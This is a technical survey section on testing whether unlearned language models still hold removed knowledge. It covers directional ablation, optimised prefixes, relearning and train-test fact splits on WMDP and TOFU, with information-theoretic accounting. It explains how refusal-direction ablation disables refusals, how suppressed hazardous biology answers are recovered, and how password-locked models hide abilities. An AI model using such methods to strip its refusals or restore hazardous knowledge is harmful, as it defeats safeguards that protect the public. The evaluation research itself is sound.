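# Testing unlearned language models with directional ablation, activation steering and linear probes

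## What unlearning should remove, and why outputs cannot show that it is gone

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. The reasons for doing this to large language models are mostly legal or safety-related. A model may have memorised a private person's details or long stretches of a copyrighted novel, or it may answer questions that would help someone build a weapon. The most direct solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the offending text, but this is usually far too expensive. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) worked with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta whose original training took more than 184,000 hours of processor time. Their procedure for removing the Harry Potter books took about one hour of processor time.

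Unlearning starts from the *original model*, which still has the knowledge, and produces an *unlearned model*. It should remove the influence of the *forget set* and keep the influence of the *retain set*. The ideal result is the *retain-only model*, which is trained on the retain set and never on the forget set, though in most cases nobody has built one. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem by this ideal, in which the unlearned model behaves as if the forget set had never been part of its training. An unlearned model can therefore be judged by how far it has actually moved from the original model toward the retain-only model.

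A model can behave like the retain-only model on every question a tester thinks of asking and still differ from it internally.

### Suppression and erasure

Eldan and Russinovich gave their two models the opening "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model continued with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and put nearly all its probability on one of those two names. The unlearned model wrote "a talking cat and a dragon".

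Two different changes could explain that reply. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights may no longer hold the link between Harry and his friends, which is called *erasure*. Or they may still hold it while something else in the computation keeps it from reaching the output, which is called *suppression*. Under suppression, the model has *hidden retention*, meaning that the knowledge remains in its weights but is missing from its normal outputs.

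Eldan and Russinovich considered and rejected a shortcut that illustrates the difference: replacing the model's internal vector for "Harry" with the vector for an ordinary name such as "Jon". Questions about Harry would then fail, but the model would still contain the story. Anyone could retrieve it by making the same swap in the prompt, asking the question, and translating the reply back.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without a change to the weights. By that standard two common methods, RMU and NPO, count as erasure, although the paper acknowledges that a little further training can restore some of what they removed. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), adds a middle level, where the knowledge is weaker but still there, and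 reserves the term "true forgetting" for removal that holds even against an attacker with full access to the model. The definition above, which ties erasure to the weights, is close to the survey's top level. It is also more useful for anyone with access to the weights, since a prompt is only one way to get at what they contain. As the survey's middle level suggests, a procedure may also erase part of a fact and suppress the rest.

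### How unlearning methods work

The simplest methods run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the next piece of text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Zhang and colleagues found that it soon wrecks the model: the loss has no upper limit, so the updates keep coming after the target text is gone, and the output turns to gibberish. Gradient difference adds a counterweight by minimising

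$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}},$$

which pushes the loss up on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself. Write $p_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the forgotten answer $y$ after the question $x$, and $p_0(y|x)$ for the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

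$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the answer becomes improbable the ratio goes to zero, the loss flattens out, and the push fades. With a very small $\beta$ the method turns back into gradient ascent. It is worth noticing that both objectives mention only the probability of particular answers. Neither refers to where the weights keep the knowledge.

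Other methods train the model to give a different answer. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) paired the questions to be forgotten with a hundred variants of "I do not know" and trained on those, along with the retain set. The Harry Potter procedure is similar. Its designers doubted that a reversed loss would work, because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. Penalising the model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" might make it unable to use the phrase "my name is". So they had another model, GPT-4, list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with bland substitutes ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), and trained on continuations that someone who didn't know the books might write.

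A third approach interferes with the model's intermediate computation. The best-known example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU steers the hidden states for hazardous text towards random targets (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*).

### Hidden states, layers and the output layer

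A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through $L$ layers in turn. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them. The resulting running sum at each token position is the *residual stream*. Its value at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$ is the *hidden state* $h_{\ell,p}$.

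After the last layer, the output layer rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z_p = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{L,p}).$$

Each entry of $z_p$ is a logit, a score for one candidate next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For the opening "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at "are".

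The friends' names do not occur in that opening, so if a hidden state contains them, they must have come from the weights. Hidden states can therefore provide evidence that the weights hold a fact. The absence of a fact from the hidden states is weaker evidence that the weights have lost it, because an unlearned model may fail to retrieve a fact that its weights still hold, and then no hidden state will contain it.

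### The test sets

For TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers each, such as which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in (historical fiction). Training a model a little further (fine-tuning it) on all 200 produces the original model. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Since they do not exist, no earlier training text describes them, so fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors gives a real retain-only model for very little money.

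A retain-only model is useful because a model can score above zero without having learned the facts being tested. Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers before it had seen any of the authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. Much of an answer repeats the question or follows from ordinary phrasing, so without a retain-only model, a tester would have to guess what a model that never learned the facts would score. Maini and colleagues used theirs to compare statistically how strongly each model favours true answers over false ones. On the smallest task, with two authors to forget, all four methods they tried left a model that was statistically distinguishable from the retain-only one.

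The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests for knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or a precursor to it. Li and colleagues collected 3,668 questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. Most safety-related unlearning work reports results on the 1,273 biology questions.

WMDP usually comes without a retain-only model. Models learn the knowledge it tests during pretraining, the long first stage of training on text from across the web, and that knowledge is scattered across documents that nobody has listed. Leaving it out would mean finding those documents and then repeating pretraining, the stage that takes the most compute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and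 their stricter filter removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents based on a list of suspect terms. The filtered model is a good reference for the unfiltered model they trained alongside it. It cannot serve as a retain-only version of Zephyr-7B, the model edited in much of the WMDP literature, because Zephyr-7B has a different training history.

Most studies therefore use 25% as a rough substitute. A model with no hazardous knowledge may still beat chance by using general biology or clues in the wording of the options, so a score a few points above 25% is weak evidence that unlearning left hazardous knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues prepared a subset of the biology questions to limit such shortcuts.

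MMLU tests whether unlearning has damaged a model's general knowledge. A check like this is necessary because a model that produced only gibberish would also fail WMDP. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to computer science. Each question usually has four options and is preceded by five worked examples, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). It lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, but the MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

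### Why a low score is not enough

Wrong answers make unlearning look successful, but they don't show whether the knowledge is gone. A model without the knowledge would answer wrongly, and so would a model that suppresses it because its last round of training rewarded wrong answers. Refusals are no more informative, since, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge and merely decline to answer.

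Researchers can try to get around refusals by scoring a model's probabilities instead of its written answers. Łucki and colleagues did this by taking the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. They tested RMU, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary form of safety training that they used to teach refusals on the same topics. DPO isn't designed to remove knowledge, yet it produced the lowest biology score, 27.9%, compared with 29.5% for NPO and 29.9% for RMU. A score near chance (25%) therefore doesn't show that knowledge has been erased, since refusal training alone can produce one.

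A slightly different prompt can reveal a fact that an unlearned model seems to have lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports an experiment with one of TOFU's invented authors, born in Kuwait City in 1956. The experimenters asked an unlearned model for the author's full name, then repeated the question and supplied the words of the answer that come before the name. Given those words, the model reliably produced the name, scoring about 0.9 on the experiment's measure of leakage throughout unlearning. The procedure had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that opens the answer, so a tester who asked only the plain question would have wrongly concluded that the name had been removed.

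The Harry Potter model has the same weakness. Its makers used GPT-4 to grade how much its continuations drew on the books, and its "familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave both models trivia questions instead. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and the gap was small on questions with two options. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score makes this particular method look more effective than it is, because a high score requires the books' vocabulary, which the training had taught the model to avoid.

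These last two results came from outputs alone, so outputs can reveal that knowledge remains, but they cannot establish that it is gone because there is always another prompt to try. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a more formal reason. A model computes its output from its hidden states. If the final, decoding part of the model is made insensitive to an answer, the output can carry almost no information about that answer, while the hidden states, which depend on the rest of the network, can carry as much as before.

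Unlearned models often retain knowledge that their outputs don't show, but not every model can be assumed to, and the frequency differs by method. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 unlearned TOFU models. For questions where a model did not produce the forgotten author's name, it checked whether the model's middle and later layers still pointed towards the name. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in the retain-only model. The figure was 100% for one method that trains "I don't know" answers and 46% for NPO, and the typical NPO model was no different from the retain-only one.

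Testing whether knowledge remains requires examining the model's hidden states, and there are three main ways to do so. *Directional ablation* removes the component of the hidden states along a chosen direction, on the hypothesis that unlearning has added a signal there that blocks the answer. *Activation steering* adds a vector to the hidden states to shift the model's output. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used steering to recover unlearned knowledge and concluded that unlearning may be closer to suppression than to removal. The third approach reads the hidden states without changing the computation, either through the model's own output layer or with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct answer from them. All three are useful only so far as they supply little or none of the missing knowledge themselves, because an answer supplied by the test is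 not evidence of what the weights held.

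## How much information an attack supplies, and why that decides what it proves

Łucki and colleagues proposed a criterion for failed unlearning that limits how much information a test may supply. Under it, unlearning fails if there is at least one way to recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge.

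*Mutual information* measures how far learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy, written $H$, gives the uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),\qquad I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. If the answer to a four-option question is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, its entropy is 2 bits. A hint that rules out two of the options carries 1 bit about the answer, and an article on some unrelated subject carries none.

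Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, treat a fact as random, although it has only one real answer, by imagining that it had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the original model had learned that date instead. If unlearning erases the date, the unlearned weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Deeb and Roger limit this definition to questions that nobody could realistically guess from general knowledge.

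The criterion's requirement that the weights stay unchanged is too lenient, because a tester can paste the answer into the prompt without changing them. O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this with their filtered models, which had never trained on the material, and the models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. This undercuts the reasoning of Łucki and colleagues that a method which doesn't modify the weights can only reach knowledge that the weights preserved. The information condition therefore has to cover every attack, including those that act on prompts or hidden states. A *low-information attack* supplies almost no information about the answers under test, while a *content-bearing attack* supplies forgotten material or closely related material.

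### Counting the bits

It is possible to work out how much information a given score requires. Take $n$ four-option questions whose answers are independent and unpredictable, and a model that gets a fraction $p$ of them right. Before seeing the model's choice, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about each answer. Afterwards the observer still doesn't know whether the choice was right, which leaves $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. If it was wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, there are three other options to choose between, which adds at most $\log_2 3$ bits. So the model's choices must carry at least

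$$n\,\bigl[\,2-H(p)-(1-p)\log_2 3\,\bigr]$$

bits about the answers. At $p=0.25$ this comes to zero, as it should for blind guessing, and at $p=1$ it comes to $2n$.

On the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, the RMU model's score of 29.9% needs about 11 bits. Łucki and colleagues raised it to 64.7% by directional ablation, and that score needs about 641. Some 630 more bits of information have turned up, and they can only have come from the question text, the weights or the attack. The chain rule for mutual information separates the three:

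$$I(Q,W,A;Y)=I(Q;Y)+I(W;Y\mid Q)+I(A;Y\mid Q,W),$$

where $Y$ is the answer key, $Q$ the question text, $W$ the unlearned weights and $A$ everything the attacker adds. Hidden retention is the middle term. To show that it is large, a tester has to show that the other two are small.

Some of the information an attacker adds is easy to bound. Suppose a tester tries 16 settings of an attack, such as different layers or strengths, and reports whichever scores best on the test questions. This choice depends on the answer key, so it leaks information, but picking one of 16 settings conveys at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. On 1,273 questions, 4 bits can raise a guesser's score from 25% to about 28%. That increase is worth correcting for, but it is far too small to explain a score of 64.7%. Picking the best setting can inflate the score more on a short test, because the same few bits are spread over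 fewer questions.

The question text is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes unpredictable answers and WMDP's answers are partly predictable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. By the same formula, that score corresponds to about 190 bits, although an attacker needs almost no information to specify the rule. An intervention that nudged the model towards long options could therefore raise its score from 29.9% to 46% without recovering any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues responded by dropping the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

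### What a vector can carry and what it does carry

Directional ablation uses a direction, which in Zephyr-7B is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as a hidden state. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 65,536 bits, enough to store the complete WMDP biology answer key 25 times. Anyone who judged attacks by the size of what they add would have to rule out ablation.

Size only sets an upper limit, however. A vector of random numbers takes up just as much space and contains nothing about biology. What matters is how the tester computed the vector, because of a result called the data processing inequality: if a vector $v$ is computed from data $D$, with no other access to the answers, then

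$$I(v;Y)\le I(D;Y).$$

A calculation cannot produce more information about the answers than its inputs contain. A vector made by averaging hidden states over thousands of prompts usually contains much less, because averaging keeps what the prompts have in common and mostly cancels what is specific to each question.

An attack's inputs include any model the tester ran. If all the hidden states come from the unlearned model, anything they reveal beyond the prompts came from the weights under test and counts as retained knowledge. If some come from the original model, which still has the answers, the information in the vector may have come from there instead. Łucki and colleagues computed their main directions by comparing the two models, but they also devised a version that uses only the unlearned model and so avoids this ambiguity.

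Łucki and colleagues optimised a prefix of about 100 tokens which, placed before any WMDP question, raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9%. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that the prefix may itself contain the answers. They estimate that the score requires about 1,430 bits, and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. Their first figure is too high because it counts 2 bits for every correct answer, including those that guessing would get right. The bound above gives about 350 bits, which if anything strengthens their objection, since the prefix can then hold about four times the information it needs.

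But the prefix was fitted to only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits at most. The optimisation also pulled the unlearned model's hidden states towards those of the original model, and Feng and colleagues tested whether information could get in that way. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted, optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions, and gave the prefix to the same Llama model without the extra training. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as evidence that the prefix carried information into the model. The result is suggestive, but the prefix might instead have helped the model use biology it already had. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by computing the attack without using any model that has the answers.

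An attack that carries a few bits could release several hundred. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, using a simple model of learning. A learner has $m$ candidate rules for responding and doesn't know which one applies. For example, it might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem". One well-chosen example can eliminate every rule but one. The example's label carries no more than a few bits, but the learner can now apply the whole remaining rule. An unlearned model that suppresses its answers could be in a similar position, where the knowledge is intact and only the choice of rule needs correcting.

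Experiments on ordinary models are consistent with this. *Bits That Count*, a companion study, found that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large fraction of its best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. A change this small can show that the ability was already in the model, because ten 16-bit parameters hold at most 160 bits, too few to contain a long list of answers.

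Feng and colleagues recommend that testers declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. For attacks that train the weights, Donoway and colleagues provide a way to measure it. Their *excess description length* adds up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

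$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss in bits, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ is the final weights. The difference estimates how much usable information the training added to the model. With random labels it averages zero, however long the training lasts. The difference also counts trivial lessons, such as answering with a single letter, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer tokens.

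### How strongly a recovery counts

The accounting says where the information could have come from. How far a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely that result would be under each explanation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{retained}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{erased}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{retained})}{P(\text{erased})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{retained})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{erased})}.$$

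The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which favours retention when it is above 1 and erasure when it is below 1. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Attack | Recovers if retained | Recovers if erased | Ratio after a recovery | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-information attack, such as ablation | 60% | 2% | 30 | 0.41 |
| Relearning on the forgotten text | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.125 |

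Relearning, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model to bring the knowledge back, is the more powerful attack, but its success is weak evidence that the model had retained the knowledge. It would often succeed even on a model that had lost everything, because fine-tuning can teach the material again. A tester who starts with a 50% probability of retention should raise it to only 61% if relearning succeeds, but to 97% if a low-information attack does.

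When attacks fail, the order reverses, and relearning gives stronger evidence than ablation. A tester who starts with a 50% estimate that the model retained the knowledge should lower it to 11% if relearning fails, because relearning nearly always works when the knowledge is there. A failed ablation should lower the estimate only to 29%, since the tester may have picked the wrong direction.

The 60% in the first row may be optimistic. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt included a password, so they knew the ability was present, and then tried to bring it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best and activation steering was not effective. If low-information attacks often fail on models known to have the ability, their failures on unlearned models are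 very weak evidence that the ability is gone.

When a relearning attack fails, testers also need to check the model's general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten subjects. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so a tester who looked only at the forgotten subjects would have mistaken them for the most thoroughly unlearned.

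The ratio of 1.6 also depends on how much forgotten text the attack trains on, and it describes a long course of training. With just five samples from the forget set, Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU model to 62.4%, a score that needs about 570 bits. Five article abstracts are very unlikely to answer hundreds of unrelated questions, so this result is much stronger evidence of retention than the one with a ratio of 1.6, even though the attack used forgotten material. Deeb and Roger object that such results lack a baseline, because nobody has established how quickly a model that had truly lost the knowledge would relearn it.

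### Attacks ranked by what they supply

The table runs from the least information about the tested answers to the most.

| Attack | What the tester puts in | What it can reveal about the tested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readout through the model's own output layer | Nothing but the question | Nothing, apart from at most 5 bits if the tester picks the best of 32 layers by test score |
| Directional ablation | An average difference between two sets of hidden states | Very little, if the unlearned model alone produced the hidden states |
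| Steering | A vector that points towards the forgotten subject | The subject, and any answers that the prompts behind the vector contained |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | General text, such as encyclopedia articles | Almost nothing, apart from how to format an answer |
| Trained linear probe | Hidden states labelled with correct answers | Up to 2 bits for each four-option training question |
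| Fine-tuning on related facts | Other facts about the forgotten subject | Whatever follows from those facts |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | The forgotten text | Potentially everything |

Recovering knowledge by fine-tuning on unrelated text is stronger evidence that the model retained it than recovering it with a trained probe, even though fine-tuning changes the whole model and the probe changes none of it. The probe is trained on correct answers, which can help it on the test if the training and test questions overlap or share a pattern.

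Łucki and colleagues chose fine-tuning data along this scale, from the forget set through the retain set to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised the RMU model's score to 61.6% and the NPO model's to 52.7%. A thousand samples restored the full score for every method they tested.

The rows for fine-tuning cover a wide range because "related" can mean almost anything. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that Lynch and colleagues had relearned Harry Potter from the first three novels, which directly answer some of the test questions. They removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from their own training text and found that the model could still produce the name. They did the same with one of TOFU's invented authors, training on questions about one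 book, "Promise by the Seine", and recovering the title of another, "Le Petit Sultan". In both settings the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further. Hu and colleagues also checked that the training text alone was not enough to infer the missing names.

Relatedness still matters. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades relearning data by relevance, found some recovery with all of its harmless data, and more when the data overlapped further with the text used for unlearning. The closer data may have partly taught the model the answers and partly improved access to what the weights already held, and the trend alone can't show how much each contributed. A result in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) is easier to interpret. Attacks aimed at biology also recovered forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts are a very poor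 source of answers about computer security, so most of the recovered knowledge was presumably still in the weights.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed an attack that has the strength of fine-tuning but supplies very little information about the test. They start with facts so unrelated that knowing one doesn't help with another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980). They have the model unlearn all the facts, then split the facts at random into a training group, $T$, and a test group, $V$. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$.

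The facts in $T$ give no information about those in $V$, so training on $T$ can't teach the model the tested answers. It can undo whatever blocks those answers, because the same unlearning procedure was applied to both groups. Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, or RTT.

They ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions sorted into unrelated categories, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. The WMDP filtering kept only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, and most of those it removed were probably harmless. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions, four for training and one for testing. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, then multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so that the result would not depend on one format.

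Their measure of success was

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%, whether Deeb and Roger had unlearned them with RMU, with gradient difference or by training on wrong answers. This rate makes an attack look stronger than the share of the gap recovered does, which is the accuracy regained divided by the accuracy lost. Guessing alone scores 25%, so the recovery rate can hardly fall below a quarter. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 70% after the attack, which is about 83% of the way from chance to the original score. Most of the information still came back, and unlearning harder didn't help much. On the dates, Deeb and Roger pushed RMU until accuracy on the retain set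 had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten answers.

The results differed for the fourth set of facts, which paired random names with random birth years that the model could learn only through extra fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rate for gradient difference and wrong-answer training was below 35%, not far above the floor. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. If they're right, TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach a model facts about fictional authors, may make some unlearning methods look better than they would on pretrained knowledge.

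Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the design directly, by running RTT on a model that had never seen any of them. The best score was 31.2%, a little above chance, but their procedure tried six learning rates and kept the best of six passes through the data. Choosing the best of 36 combinations can add nearly ten points to a guesser's score on 157 questions, so this selection could explain the excess without any leak between the facts.

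In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT appeared to recover the forgotten information for all the methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and wrong-answer training.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether RTT finds knowledge that is definitely there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The facts had to survive in the untouched first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35%, and RTT quickly brought it back to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the attack could still miss facts that were hidden one by one, each in a different place. In that case, unblocking $T$ would not unblock $V$. The design also doesn't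 work for a skill such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

Researchers still use the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to WMDP and the twentieth-century dates, and measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on the held-out facts. It compares unlearned models that start from nearly the same score, because a 20-point rise means different things from different starting points.

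### General ability that returns with the facts

Even a low-information attack may restore more than the forgotten facts. RMU disrupts the model's hidden states on hazardous topics, so the model can't reason about the question at all. It can't rule out an absurd option, apply ordinary biology or use an option's suspicious length as a clue. If ablation clears the disruption, all of these abilities return together. Unlearning wasn't meant to remove them, so the points gained through them are not evidence that it failed. MMLU may not reveal the damage, because the disruption may be confined to the forgotten topic.

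Comparison with a retain-only model addresses this objection, because that model's score shows how accurate a model can be with general ability alone. If an attack raises an unlearned model's accuracy only to that score, it may only have repaired the model. Any accuracy above that score must come from something else, and after a low-information attack the most likely source is information still in the weights.

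The retain-only model should also undergo the same attack, because attacks can raise the scores of models that have nothing to recover. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on between 100 and 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about people it had never encountered, evidently because the questions share patterns that a model can pick up. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked hidden states. They optimised a disturbance to make models answer 32 held-out questions correctly, which supplied at most 64 bits, and it raised their filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test. The attack no longer worked when they scored each answer on its own, without showing the options. They suspect it had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

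Fine-tuning on unrelated text seems safer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes the ideal, in which fine-tuning a retain-only model on harmless data does not bring back the target. As in that ideal, training O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on WikiText did not change their biology scores. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles hidden states for unwanted topics.

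Sometimes the baseline itself moves. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Those facts help predict one another, so a model retrained without some of them can partly infer them again as it learns new ones. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's gain from the unlearned model's gain under identical training:

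$$\text{leakage}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{unlearned}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{retrained}}.$$

In one test, an unlearned model ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. After further training on other facts, the unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten facts than the retrained model did, and the difference was about as large as the amount unlearning had removed.

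Zephyr-7B has no retain-only version, so the 46% scored by choosing the longest option can serve as a rough and fairly demanding substitute for that version's score, although a model that combined this trick with general biology might do better. Ablation raised the RMU model's score by 34.8 points, 18.7 of them above 46%. Those 18.7 points correspond to about 450 bits, more than a hundred times the 4 bits that picking the best of 16 settings could supply.

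## Removing the direction that suppresses an answer

Directional ablation, the attack that raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 64.7%, began as a way to study refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that strongly affected refusal. Removing it from the hidden states stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request for three health benefits of yoga. Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning also works through such a direction. If it does, removing that direction should restore the model's answers without the attacker having to supply them.

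### Finding a direction and taking it out

The tester collects two sets of hidden states at the same layer, set $A$ with the suppressing signal and set $B$ without it. Averaging each set and subtracting gives the *difference of means*, which the tester then scales to length 1:

$$d=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{h\in A}h-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{h\in B}h,\qquad r=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

From then on, whenever the model runs, the tester replaces each hidden state $h$ with

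$$h'=h-(h\cdot r)\,r.$$

The dot product $h\cdot r$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$. The subtraction removes that component of $h$ and leaves the part at right angles to $r$ unchanged.

Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let set $A$ contain $(2,6,3)$ and $(0,4,5)$, with mean $(1,5,4)$, and let set $B$ contain $(0,2,1)$ and $(2,0,1)$, with mean $(1,1,1)$. The difference is $(0,4,3)$, which has length 5, so $r=(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)$. Now the unlearned Harry Potter model reads "Harry Potter's two best friends are" and reaches the hidden state $h=(2,3,1)$. Its dot product with $r$ is $2.4+0.6=3$, so

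$$h'=(2,3,1)-3\,(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)=(2,\,0.6,\,-0.8).$$

Suppose the output layer scores "Ron" by the first number minus the second, and "a" (the start of "a talking cat") by the second number alone. Before ablation, "Ron" scores $-1$ and "a" scores 3. Afterwards, "Ron" scores 1.4 and "a" scores 0.6, so the model names Ron. The first number in the hidden state, which favours "Ron", is 2 both before and after ablation. The ablation only lowers the second number, from 3 to 0.6.

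The tester uses the same $r$ for every question, so $r$ can't supply "Ron" for this question and a different name for the next. The information that distinguishes the answers has to come from the model. Ablation can fail even when the model still has the knowledge. If the answer lies partly along $r$, the subtraction removes part of the answer too.

Arditi and colleagues remove the direction at every layer and every token position. They also show how to get the same result by editing the weights. Each matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream becomes

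$$W'=W-r\,r^{\top}W.$$

The matrices that write to the residual stream are those that produce the initial token vectors and the output matrices of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. If none of these matrices can add a component along $r$, the residual stream never has one.

The two versions match only if $r$ is the same throughout the network, but Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer. Editing one layer's matrices would not remove what earlier layers had already added along that layer's direction, so a tester using per-layer directions has to subtract the component along each one while the model runs.

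Averages are sensitive to outliers, and Zephyr-7B's hidden states for the marker that opens a text and for the first line breaks lie very far from all the others. When Łucki and colleagues computed directions from the unlearned model alone, they found it crucial to discard tokens more than three standard deviations out.

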